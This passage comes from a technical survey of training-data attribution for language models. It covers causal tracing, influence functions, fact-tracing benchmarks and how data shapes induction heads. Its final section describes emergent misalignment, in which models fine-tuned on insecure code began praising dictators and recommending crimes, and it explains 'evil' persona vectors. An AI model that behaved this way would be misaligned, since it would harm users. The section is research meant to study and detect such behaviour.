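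They also changed the editing task to make it more like causal tracing. Besides inserting a false fact, they tried erasing the true one, strengthening it, and pushing the model toward the answer it gives when the subject is noisy. In another variant, called fact forcing, they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It helped most with fact forcing, the task most similar to tracing.

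Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute, because all layers add to the same residual stream. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues similarly conjecture that any middle layer could hold any fact. If that conjecture is right, a successful edit is poor evidence of which layer holds the fact.

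Hase and colleagues say this doesn't refute causal tracing, because tracing shows where information about the answer is present while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing shows where changing the weights best alters the answer. They still credit tracing with revealing the role of MLP layers at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

This reply defends tracing but gives up the main evidence for it. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best possible edit at a given location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as training the whole model. They conclude that changing a behavior as intended by editing a location is little or no evidence that the model encodes the behavior there. The problem is worse for an audit trail, because even a perfect edit shows only that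 someone can write a fact into a layer, not that pretraining stored the original fact there.

### Influence, divided among layers and tokens

Finding out what pretraining did requires starting from the documents. In 2023 Grosse and colleagues computed influence functions for language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used the log-probability of a completion as φ and scanned at least 10 million pretraining sequences for most of their analyses. They approximated the influence with EK-FAC, which ignores interactions between layers, so each sequence's influence is a sum with one term per layer.

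Grosse and colleagues averaged each layer's share of the influence over the 500 most influential training sequences for each of 50 prompts. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the average influence was spread almost evenly from the bottom layers to the top, but individual prompts looked quite different. Most of the influence was in the upper layers for simple factual completions and famous quotations, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

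They also ranked sequences using only a third of the layers at a time. For the prompt "Inflation is often measured using" and the completion "the Consumer Price Index", the top sequences for the lower and upper thirds both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index". The top sequence for the middle third discussed trade deficits, housing prices and consumer confidence without mentioning it.

A training sequence's score can also be split by token. When the model completed "The first President of the United States was" with "George Washington", one influential passage was about Washington's Thanksgiving proclamations. Its score came largely from the tokens just before "George", where the model has to predict the name. A token's share doesn't measure the effect of deleting that token, because the gradient at each position depends on the text before and after it.

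The training sequences that most influenced larger models were related to the prompt in meaning, not only in wording. For a binary search program whose variable names had been replaced by single letters, the top sequence for the 810-million-parameter model merely repeated those letters, while the top sequences for the largest model included a Java binary search. In the smallest model, English sequences that influenced an English prompt had almost no influence on its Korean and Turkish translations, but this influence increased with model size. The top sequences for simple facts changed less with scale, and even for the smallest model they often contained the information needed to complete the sentence.

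No single document accounted for an answer. An influence score of 1 would mean that one more copy of a sequence in the training data raises the completion's log-probability by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7, but scores above 0.1 were rare. Grosse and colleagues infer that the model learned these completions from many sequences together, so it will often be a mistake to look for one document that taught a fact.

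Grosse and colleagues' most surprising result was that a sequence's influence depended on its word order. Influential sequences for the presidential prompt consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test this, they wrote sequences about an invented fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a sequence barely changed its influence as long as the name came last. Putting the name first cut the influence sharply. Deleting the rest of the sentence then made almost no further difference, so the remaining influence apparently came from the name alone.

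Translation showed the same pattern. Putting the Mandarin before the English in one passage reduced its influence from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

ROME has a similar asymmetry. Meng and colleagues needed separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". Grosse and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both findings. A model represents the words it has read in its lower layers and works out the words it will predict in its upper layers, so learning to predict Washington's name from his office changes different weights from learning to predict his office from his name. This is the closest agreement between the two lines of research, but neither group retrained a model to test it. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that real training might generalize across word orders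 in ways that influence functions miss.

### Documents that state a fact and documents that influence it

A natural way to test a training-data attribution method is to check whether it finds documents that state the recalled fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) called this task fact tracing and built the first benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*. They fine-tuned MT5-base, a multilingual language model, on about 1.5 million fill-in-the-blank examples made from Wikipedia sentences with labeled facts. They then selected facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterward, so the sentences that taught the model those facts should be among the fine-tuning examples.

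The study compared three ways of ranking training sentences. TracIn compares the gradient of a training example with the gradient of the test prompt at several points in training. A second method compares the model's internal representations of the two texts. The third, BM25, is a standard search formula that doesn't use the model. It counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones.

BM25 had the highest mean reciprocal rank (MRR), at 0.78, followed by the comparison of representations at 0.64 and TracIn at 0.49. MRR averages 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a method that always ranks a correct sentence first scores 1. Using checkpoints from pretraining raised TracIn's score to 0.62. These comparisons favored the model-based methods, which had to rank only a few hundred candidates per fact, always including all the correct sentences.

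Akyürek and colleagues attribute much of the gap to saturation. As in the two-weight model, an example that the model already fits gets a score close to zero. Their second benchmark avoids saturation by using invented facts about entities with names like "entity-4" or "IV-entity". The varied names also reduce word overlap between a question and its sources. TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 on this benchmark, and BM25 scored 0.88.

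BM25 succeeds on real facts partly because of how the questions are worded. When *FASTTRACK* (2024) paraphrases the queries, BM25's precision and recall both drop by a wide margin. For one claim about a company's web audience, BM25's first result supported the claim, but the second contradicted it and the third was irrelevant. BM25's lead over gradient methods has still persisted on the original benchmark. In *DATE-LM* (2025), BM25 has an MRR of 0.68 with Pythia-1B, a small open model, while the best gradient method reaches 0.35 and EK-FAC reaches 0.20.

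All of these scores depend on the assumption that the documents stating a fact are the ones that made the model recall it. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues tested this assumption in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a public web corpus of 365 million passages, and developed a gradient method, TrackStar, that can score every passage.

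TrackStar computes each passage's gradient and corrects for weights whose gradients are always large. It then compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, reduces the components along directions that all factual prompts share, and scales the vector to length 1. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector with the prompt's. Without the scaling, long, irrelevant passages could score high because they tend to have large gradients. Removing both the scaling and the correction for shared directions lowered MRR on C4 from 0.338 to 0.003.

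For each of 5,415 facts, Chang and colleagues took the ten top-ranked passages from each method. They used a separate language model to judge whether each passage states the fact. To test whether a passage influences recall of the fact, they trained the finished model for one step on that passage alone and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They call this a tail-patch.

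| Method | MRR for passages stating the fact | Facts with such a passage in the top 10 | Average change in the answer's probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54 points |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

BM25 was about twice as good as TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raised the answer's probability two and a half times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those labeled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 percentage points on average, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar picked.

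Many of the influential passages that don't state the fact have an understandable connection to it. The model correctly completed "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of" with "Addis Ababa", and TrackStar's top passage was a biography of a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. That passage may have helped the model associate the first name with Ethiopia. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. Other passages only mentioned the answer, which can make a model more likely to give that answer whatever the subject. A few were noise, such as the advertisement for a comics podcast that was the top result for "Cadillac was formed in the city of".

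The tail-patch test intervenes on the model, but it favors TrackStar because TrackStar selects passages whose gradients point the same way as the prompt's, and the test then takes a step along the passage's gradient. The test also takes place at the end of training, so it can miss the passages that originally taught a fact, since another step on text the model has already learned the fact from may change little. Chang and colleagues would have preferred to remove passages and retrain, but they consider that infeasible for full-scale pretraining.

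The two kinds of document overlap more in better models. TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often as the models grew and as each trained on more text. Chang and colleagues suggest that more capable models rely more on passages that state the fact.

By late 2026, fact tracing had better tests but no general solution. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses only invented facts, so that only the documents written to contain them can be their source, and changes one property of the training corpus at a time. Redundant documents and distractors both made attribution worse, and scoring each document on only its highest-scoring tokens improved it. Word search is still better for finding a source to cite, while gradient methods are better for finding text that would change the answer. Neither method identifies which documents a large model needed to learn a fact.

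### Do the layers match?

There are now four answers to the question of which layer matters for a fact, and they come from different models:

| Measurement | Model | Layers that stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing (Meng and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL | MLP layers around layer 15 of 48, at the subject's last token |
| Success of ROME edits (Hase and colleagues) | GPT-J | Almost any layer except the last |
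| Influence by layer (Grosse and colleagues) | 52-billion-parameter model | Upper layers, for simple factual completions |
| Best layer for TracIn's ranking (Akyürek and colleagues) | MT5-base | The embedding layer |

The layers that carry influence don't seem to match the layers that causal tracing finds. For simple facts, most of the influence was in the upper layers. Grosse and colleagues do see some agreement with Meng and colleagues, because ranking sequences by the middle layers alone brought up text related by topic instead of wording. But that result concerns the kind of text each layer responds to, rather than how much influence the layer carries.

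The agreement on MLP layers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Grosse and colleagues computed influence only for MLP weights and so could not have found a role for attention. They limited the computation this way partly because Meng and colleagues had already located facts in MLP layers.

No published study appears to measure both on the same facts in the same model, so the mismatch could be due to a difference between models. If a direct comparison still showed the mismatch, it could have several explanations.

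The most likely explanation is that the two methods measure different things. Causal tracing compares a prompt with an intact subject to the same prompt with a noisy one, so it excludes anything that makes "Seattle" probable regardless of the subject. Influence on the log-probability of "Seattle" includes these effects, so it would count passages that merely mention the answer, and those might well act through upper layers that help produce the word. A fairer comparison would use the same contrast for both methods, with φ set to the log-probability of "Seattle" after the intact prompt minus its log-probability after the noisy one.

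The two results could also differ because of timing. A model might learn to look up the Space Needle in its middle layers early in training, then spend the rest of training refining its choice of words in its upper layers. Influence functions use gradients at the final weights, which may reflect little of that early learning. Alternatively, the layer shares may be wrong, since EK-FAC ignores the curvature between layers.

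The last possibility is that the mismatch is real, and documents change an answer largely through weights outside the site that causal tracing finds. An audit that traced a document's effect on that site, and the site's effect on the answer, would then miss most of the document's effect on the answer, even if both steps were correct.

OLMo2-7B would be a good model for settling whether causal tracing finds the layers where training stores a fact, because its developers have published its training data and *Moir* has already done the tracing. The effects spread over layers 8–14 of 32, with a peak at layer 11. Starting from one checkpoint, a researcher could train two copies, one with documents about invented people and places and one without. Copying the MLP weights from the first copy into the second, a few layers at a time, would show which layers store the facts. If layers 8–14 were enough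 to transfer the facts, causal tracing would have found the right layers. If the transfer also needed the upper layers, an account of how the documents lead to the model's answers would have to include those layers too.

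## Induction heads: from repetitive text to a copying circuit

Recalled facts are hard to trace because pretraining a large model again without particular documents costs too much. Induction heads, which are attention heads that copy text from earlier in the prompt, are more practical to study. They form early in training, even in models with a few million parameters, so researchers can change the training data, retrain the model and check whether the heads still form.

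### How an induction head copies

Suppose a story introduces someone named Zorald Pfaff and later mentions "Zorald" again. Even a model that never saw the name in training will probably predict "Pfaff". Induction heads make this possible: after the tokens A B … A, they raise the probability of B. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head. If each name is a single token, the two heads work together like this:

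1. At every position, the previous-token head records which token came just before. At "Pfaff", it records "Zorald".
2. When "Zorald" appears again, the induction head attends to the position with that record, which is "Pfaff".
3. The induction head copies "Pfaff" to the current position, which raises its logit.

Researchers detect these heads with the prefix-matching score. They give the model s random tokens and then the same tokens again, so that only copying can predict the second half. For each repeated token, they measure how much attention the head pays to the token that came next the first time, and then they average:

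score = 1/(s − 1) × Σᵢ A(s + i, i + 1), with i running from 1 to s − 1

A(q, k) is the share of the head's attention at position q that goes to position k. In the sequence "cup nine fox blue cup nine fox", s is 4, and the second "cup" at position 5 should attend to "nine" at position 2. A head that always attends to the right token scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) finds a head with a score between 0.87 and 0.98 in each of eight small open models, compared with about 0.01 for a random head.

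A high prefix-matching score shows that a head attends to the right token, but not that it copies that token. To test for copying, Chen and colleagues wrote prompts containing a random sequence A B C, then a gap, then A B. They measured how far the logit of C fell when they ablated the head. In a 14-million-parameter model, this drop grew over the same stretch of training as the score did.

### Scoring training text by its effect on one head

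The method that Chen and colleagues developed, Mechanistic Data Attribution, asks which training samples strengthened a particular component. They applied it to the four smallest models in the Pythia family, which have between 14 million and 160 million parameters. It has five steps:

1. Choose a metric that identifies the component. For induction heads, this is the prefix-matching score. In the smallest model it led to head 3 in layer 3.
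2. Find the attribution window, the part of training in which the head forms. It opens when the score rises above the noise level of about 0.1 and closes when it reaches 0.4 to 0.5. In the smallest model, this took from step 1,000 to step 1,999, during which the model trained on about a million samples.
3. Choose the parameter subspace, the weights that belong to the component. An attention head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where it attends, while the value and output matrices determine what it moves from there. For induction heads, the subspace contains all four.
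4. Choose a probe function f that measures how well the component does its job. For induction heads, f is the amount that the head adds directly to the logits of the correct tokens in random repeated sequences.
5. Compute the influence of every sample in the window on f.

The last step uses the familiar influence formula, but with the probe in place of the loss on a test example:

I(z) = −∇f(θₕ)ᵀ Hₕ⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₕ)

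Here θₕ is the head's weights, and both gradients and the curvature matrix Hₕ cover only those weights. A positive score predicts that giving sample z more weight would make the head copy more strongly.

Chen and colleagues use EK-FAC for the curvature and treat the query and key matrices as one block, because attention depends on the product of their outputs. The value and output matrices are each a separate block, and a sample's score is the sum over all three blocks. As in the two-weight model, restricting the score to these blocks misses indirect effects, such as the effect of text that improves the previous-token head.

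When Chen and colleagues replaced the probe with one that measured only attention to the right token, the selected samples did less to speed up the head's formation. A useful sample apparently has to train what the head copies as well as where it attends.

### Deleting and repeating the top samples

Chen and colleagues tested their scores by retraining all four models with the original settings, data order and random seeds. In the deletion runs, they set the gradients of the highest-scoring samples to zero, so the model learned nothing from them. In the augmentation runs, they inserted extra copies of those samples at a chosen step. The selected samples made up at most about 10% of the samples in the window, except in one augmentation run, where they made up 12%.

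Deletion delayed or weakened the induction heads, and augmentation made them form sooner. Deleting or inserting the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The same tests gave similar results for previous-token heads. This is some of the field's strongest evidence linking training data to a component, because the interventions worked in both directions, on two kinds of head, and in four models.

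The highest-scoring samples were full of repetition. They included XML files with long blocks of encoded data, LaTeX, program code, database rows and apparently meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This makes sense because such text gives a copying head a lot to predict. To test whether a simple search for repeated phrases would have found equally useful samples, Chen and colleagues inserted other samples that matched the selected ones in their repeated two- and three-token sequences, their entropy and their domain. These samples had a weaker effect, so the influence scores contain information beyond a count of repetitions.

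Samples that help one induction head tend to help the others. In the 14-million-parameter model, the top samples for three induction heads overlapped heavily, but overlapped much less with those for three other heads. The top 100,000 samples for one induction head also scored about ten times as high for other induction heads as for most remaining heads. When Chen and colleagues deleted or repeated samples chosen for one head, the other induction heads changed too.

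This makes the result more general but ties the samples less specifically to any one head. The samples seem to teach the model to copy, which several heads can do, rather than to form one particular head. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened after an intervention, including one whose score fell by 0.26, while others grew stronger. An audit of that head alone would have missed the compensation by other heads.

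Chen and colleagues also tried to reproduce the useful patterns artificially. They gave the 2,000 top samples from the smallest model to DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, which extracted about 900 templates and wrote a program to generate text from each. They then added the synthetic text while the heads were forming:

| Model | Synthetic samples added | Head score without them | Head score with them | Relative gain |
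|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| Pythia-31M | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| Pythia-70M | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.84% |

The largest model's own templates raised its score by only 2.56%, less than templates from the smallest model did. This suggests that a small model can help find useful data for a larger one. But the gains look bigger as percentages than they are, since each score rose by only about 0.05. Chen and colleagues also measured these scores at the end of the training interval, so we can't tell from them whether a head became permanently stronger or only strengthened earlier.

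For larger models, the only evidence is the list of samples. Chen and colleagues scored samples for OLMo-2-1B and OLMo-2-7B, which took 80 and 384 GPU-hours, but did not retrain either model. The top samples for the 7-billion-parameter model included a table of monthly figures and a list of near-identical search phrases about magnesium tablets. These samples look plausible, and their repetition is more abstract than in the smallest model's samples.

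### Why the heads form anyway

In the 14-million-parameter model, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the summed positive influence, yet induction heads continued to develop when Chen and colleagues masked 95% of the samples in the window. These two findings seem hard to reconcile. The deletion and augmentation runs also ended with similar scores.

In Chen and colleagues' explanation, the heads form as small changes accumulate steadily. Many samples push the weights in the same direction, and the influential ones have a larger effect. These influential samples were spread evenly over the window, with no burst just before the head appeared. Samples from earlier or later in training also worked as substitutes for them between steps 1,400 and 1,500, so the heads don't seem to depend on a special document.

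In a simple hypothetical calculation, deleting or duplicating the most influential training samples changes only when the induction head forms. Suppose the average sample moves the head 1 unit closer to forming, and the head forms after 1,000 steps. If the top 10% of samples supply half of the total progress, deleting them lowers the average to 0.56 units, and the head forms after about 1,800 steps. Duplicating them raises the average to 1.36 units, and the head forms after about 730 steps.

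The masking experiment is also consistent with this explanation. Chen and colleagues chose the masked 95% at random, so the remaining 5% contained the same proportion of XML and LaTeX as before, and the average push stayed at 1, with more noise. If the optimizer still takes steps of about the same size, the head should form at roughly the usual time. The experiment shows that the head can form from far fewer samples, but not that it can form without repetitive ones.

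Data can therefore control how fast a circuit forms without being its only cause. No sample in the top 10% was necessary for the head to exist, but as a group they affected when it appeared. To show whether deleting samples prevents a head from forming or only delays it, a retraining test has to continue until the scores level off. In the calculation above, a researcher who checked the model at step 1,500 would find no head in the deletion run and might conclude that the deleted samples were essential.

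### Removing repetition altogether

Testing whether the heads need repetition at all requires removing it from the whole training signal. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) did this with a 1-billion-parameter model in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same context. These tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. They call this method HAPAX, after the linguistic term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

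The rule excluded 31.7% of all tokens. Ordinary text contains so much repetition that deleting a tenth of the samples still leaves plenty for an induction head to learn from.

By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than an ordinarily trained model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. A control run again shows that which tokens are excluded matters more than how many. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 93.5% for a model trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, and 13.3% for HAPAX.

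Some copying survived, partly because the rule requires exact matches. "National" with a space in front is a different token from "National" without one, so a model can still learn to copy between them. A stricter rule that also excluded similar tokens cut copying accuracy by 89%, but it removed more than half of the training signal. Some heads also appear to be biased toward prefix matching before training. When Şahin and colleagues patched previous-token information into a model with random weights, the highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

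HAPAX also shows why the prefix-matching score needs a second test to identify induction heads. Of the ten heads with the highest scores in the HAPAX model, six had the attention pattern of an induction head but lowered the logit of the token they attended to, whereas an induction head raises it.

### Susceptibilities and patterning

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, obtained an even stronger result in a 3-million-parameter language model with two layers and 16 attention heads. They selected the tokens using susceptibility, a measure that Baker and colleagues introduced in *Structural Inference*. A susceptibility estimates how a component would respond if one token counted slightly more in training.

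Estimating it doesn't require retraining. Researchers make many small random changes to the trained weights, favoring changes that keep the loss low. They then compute

χ = −Cov(φₕ, ℓ − L)

where φₕ is the rise in the overall loss due to changes in the head's weights alone, ℓ is the loss on the token in question, and L is the overall loss. The result resembles an influence score, but its target is how freely the head's weights can vary without harming the model, instead of how well the head copies.

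Each token has 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. Baker and colleagues looked for the main axes along which these numbers vary. The second axis separated tokens that complete a repeated pair from other tokens, and the heads of the induction circuit from other heads. This suggests a link between repetition in the data and the induction circuit, but the evidence is a statistical pattern in an already trained network.

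Wang and Murfet tested the link by running the method in reverse, which they call patterning. If χ is the matrix of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the weights of the training tokens should change the components by dμ = χ dh. To get a desired change in the components, they solve this equation for dh. For the induction circuit, the solution reweights each token according to its position on the second axis.

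They trained four models for each of four weightings of the tokens that most strongly complete a repeated pattern. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. Doubling or quadrupling the weight made them form earlier and score higher. Models with normal weights typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with quadruple weights often had three.

This is better evidence that data determine whether a circuit forms, because training continued to about 20,000 steps, well past the point when the circuit usually forms. But the intervention was not entirely precise, because removing the repeated tokens also changed how the heads responded to numbers and parts of words. Selecting the tokens took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

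Patterning can also influence which of two algorithms a model learns. Wang and Murfet trained a small transformer to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The model could instead learn to check only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. This shortcut gives the right answer on all the training data, which exclude strings such as "))((" that have equal numbers of each but are not correctly nested.

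When the researchers added strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, all 100 retrained models learned to count. A second set of strings shifted the balance toward checking the nesting, as intended. The researchers had predicted that these strings would make counting a more complex solution, but the strings made nesting a simpler one instead. A retraining test can therefore support the link between data and outcome even when the explanation behind the prediction is wrong.

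### When the data arrives

A training sample's influence also changes during training and can even reverse, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. In a small network that learns the properties of animals and plants, training on a dog initially helps it learn about sparrows, because both are animals. Later, when the network has to tell mammals from birds, training on the dog hinders learning about sparrows. Retraining without the dog confirmed the pattern.

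Lee and colleagues track influence over training by making small random changes to the weights at each checkpoint and measuring how the losses on two tokens vary together. In Pythia-14M, the influence of repeated tokens on one another began to grow after about 128 steps and peaked at around step 30,000.

They then intervened by training a 3-million-parameter model several times with the same initialization and data order, multiplying the weight of repeated tokens by four during a different 500-step period each time. Without intervention, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight around step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form as early as step 5,000. Extra weight in the first 1,500 steps delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming, and it made little difference between steps 2,000 and 2,500. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work on data and induction heads, including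 this study, as primarily observational, which overlooks this experiment.

This result is compatible with the finding that influential samples from any part of the window are useful, because the two experiments varied different things. Chen and colleagues varied where the samples came from but always used them at the same point in training, whereas Lee and colleagues varied when the model trained on them. Together, the experiments suggest that many repetitive samples are interchangeable, but that they help only once the model has developed enough to learn from them. An influence score from the end of training would miss this dependence on timing, as would an audit trail that listed the documents without recording when the model trained on them.

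### Do induction heads explain in-context learning?

In-context learning means using information in a prompt to make better predictions later in the same prompt, with no change to the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by literal copying but claims more broadly that they play a major role in in-context learning in general. If that is right, it could be possible to trace a wide range of abilities through induction heads back to repetitive text in the training data.

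Chen and colleagues present their retraining runs as direct causal evidence for this claim. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50, so a more negative number means the model benefits more from context. Deleting the influential samples weakened both the induction heads and in-context learning, and repeating them strengthened both.

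These runs show that the samples affect both the induction heads and the improvement, but not that the heads cause the improvement. Repetitive files might also train other parts of the model to use distant text, and those parts might account for the improvement. Chen and colleagues concede that hidden confounders are possible. The previous-token head is an obvious candidate because it feeds the induction head and may be useful for other things, and the induction-head scores don't include it. Swapping only the induction heads' activations between models trained with and without the extra samples would show how much of the improvement comes from those heads.

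Another problem is that their measure of in-context learning may mostly measure copying. On a nearly identical measure that Şahin and colleagues tracked during training, the ordinary model improved suddenly and the HAPAX model got worse. When they included only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. If the original measure mostly reflects copying, the retraining runs show mainly that training on data that builds copying heads makes a model better at copying.

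HAPAX models also did well on tasks that copying can't solve, such as naming the capital of Egypt after seeing the examples "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing". Over 34 such tasks, average accuracy was 19.5% with HAPAX and 20.6% with ordinary training. In some tasks, however, the correct answer can happen to appear among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those cases, accuracy was 22.1% with HAPAX and 15.1% with ordinary training, so part of the ordinary model's success had come from copying answers.

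Accuracy was low on some of these tasks, and HAPAX reduced copying without eliminating it. The result is still strong evidence against the idea that induction heads must form in the usual sudden way before a model can learn more abstract tasks from examples.

More induction activity doesn't guarantee better in-context learning either. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into the training data of models with 0.13 billion to 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated once. In the two smaller sizes, induction heads appeared in earlier layers than in models trained only on natural text. But at 1 billion parameters, induction activity peaked earlier and higher in the model trained only on natural text.

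The exercises made little difference to standard benchmarks. On a set of simple tasks taught through examples, such as capitalizing a word, the largest model did best with natural text alone. Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer (at least one per layer) and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on the simple tasks:

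| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With copying exercises: induction heads removed | With copying exercises: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing random heads should not improve accuracy by 17%, so the numbers for the smallest model are noisy. But at every size, removing induction heads did more damage in the model trained on natural text. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises create several heads that can replace one another, so none is essential. Experiments by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, also suggest that heads share the work, because the contributions of several induction heads add up in models trained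 on synthetic data.

The exercises also displaced natural text and made the models slightly worse at predicting it. This may partly explain why the results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, whose synthetic data left general language modeling unchanged. The choice of outcome may also contribute to the difference. Chen and colleagues judged their synthetic data by the strength of the heads, and Sabry and Belz show that stronger heads do not necessarily improve performance on tasks.

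Ablation supports a role for induction heads in copying, though not an exclusive one. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the top induction head significantly reduced in-context copying in three models with 125 million to 410 million parameters. Removing the MLP in the same layer reduced copying by at least as much. In the GPT-2 family, removing the head had either a weak effect or no statistically significant effect.

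Other heads may matter more for in-context learning in general. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning. The second kind is responsible for tasks such as translating a word. The two kinds work independently. When the researchers ablated the token-copying heads, models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise have repeated word for word.

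## Emergent misalignment: from fine-tuning examples through a concept direction

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. It is harder to measure than the performance of an induction head, which can be measured by the logit of a single token. Retraining takes much less compute, though, because the fine-tuning set has a few thousand examples instead of billions. Researchers can remove some of them, fine-tune again and count the harmful answers. Inside the model, they usually study a concept direction instead of a head or a layer, and it is not obvious that the bad examples cause the harmful behavior through that direction.

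Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*). The examples paired ordinary coding requests with code that had undisclosed security holes. When they presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

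φ is usually the share of misaligned answers. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

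The effect can also depend on incidental properties of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that response length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues look for directions in a model's activations that represent character traits such as evil or sycophancy. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) describe the recipe for an "evil" vector in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*:

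1. Ask the model the same questions under two system prompts (standing instructions), one telling it to be evil and one telling it to be helpful.
2. Keep the questions for which a judge model confirms that the evil prompt produced evil answers and the helpful prompt produced good ones.
3. At a chosen layer, average the activations over the tokens of the answers, and subtract the helpful average from the evil one.

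The result is a persona vector v. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that a model tends to express the trait more strongly the farther fine-tuning moves it along v. They also found that training on math problems with invalid solutions makes a model more evil, and proposed projecting training data onto the vector to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders find related directions, called persona features, which *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) links to pretraining text.

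### From an influence function to a dot product

A persona vector can also be the target of an influence function, an idea that Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) develop in *Concept Influence*. The usual target is the loss on one harmful answer, which also depends on the parts of the answer that aren't harmful. In their example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer to training text about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants.

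Concept Influence replaces the loss with the strength of the concept:

φ(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here x is a question together with a harmful answer, and a(x, θ) is the activation it produces at the layer where v was found. The rest of the influence function stays the same:

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

(The published version of this formula omits the minus sign.)

This makes the query about evil instead of particular words, but discards everything that happens between that layer and the output. Kowal and colleagues read the activation at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. Weights above layer 20 can't affect φ, so their part of ∇φ is zero. EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, so the score omits any effect a training example has through the top layers.

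Computing these gradients for every example is slow, but Kowal and colleagues show how to simplify the formula step by step. Let J(x) be the matrix of derivatives of the activation with respect to the weights, and let g(z) be the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation. By the chain rule, ∇φ = J(x)ᵀv and, for the relevant weights, ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg(z).

**Set the curvature to the identity.** With H = I, the score becomes

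I(z) ≈ −vᵀ M g(z), where M = J(x) J(z)ᵀ

This leaves out how training examples constrain one another. In the two-weight model, it would miss example B's effect on the output at (1, 0).

**Drop the Jacobians.** With M = I as well, the score becomes

I(z) ≈ −v · g(z)

M describes how much a weight change learned from z carries over to x. For a single linear layer, M is the dot product of the two inputs times the identity matrix, so training on z affects x only to the extent that their inputs are similar. Setting M = I treats every training example as equally relevant to the test question and removes the test question from the formula.

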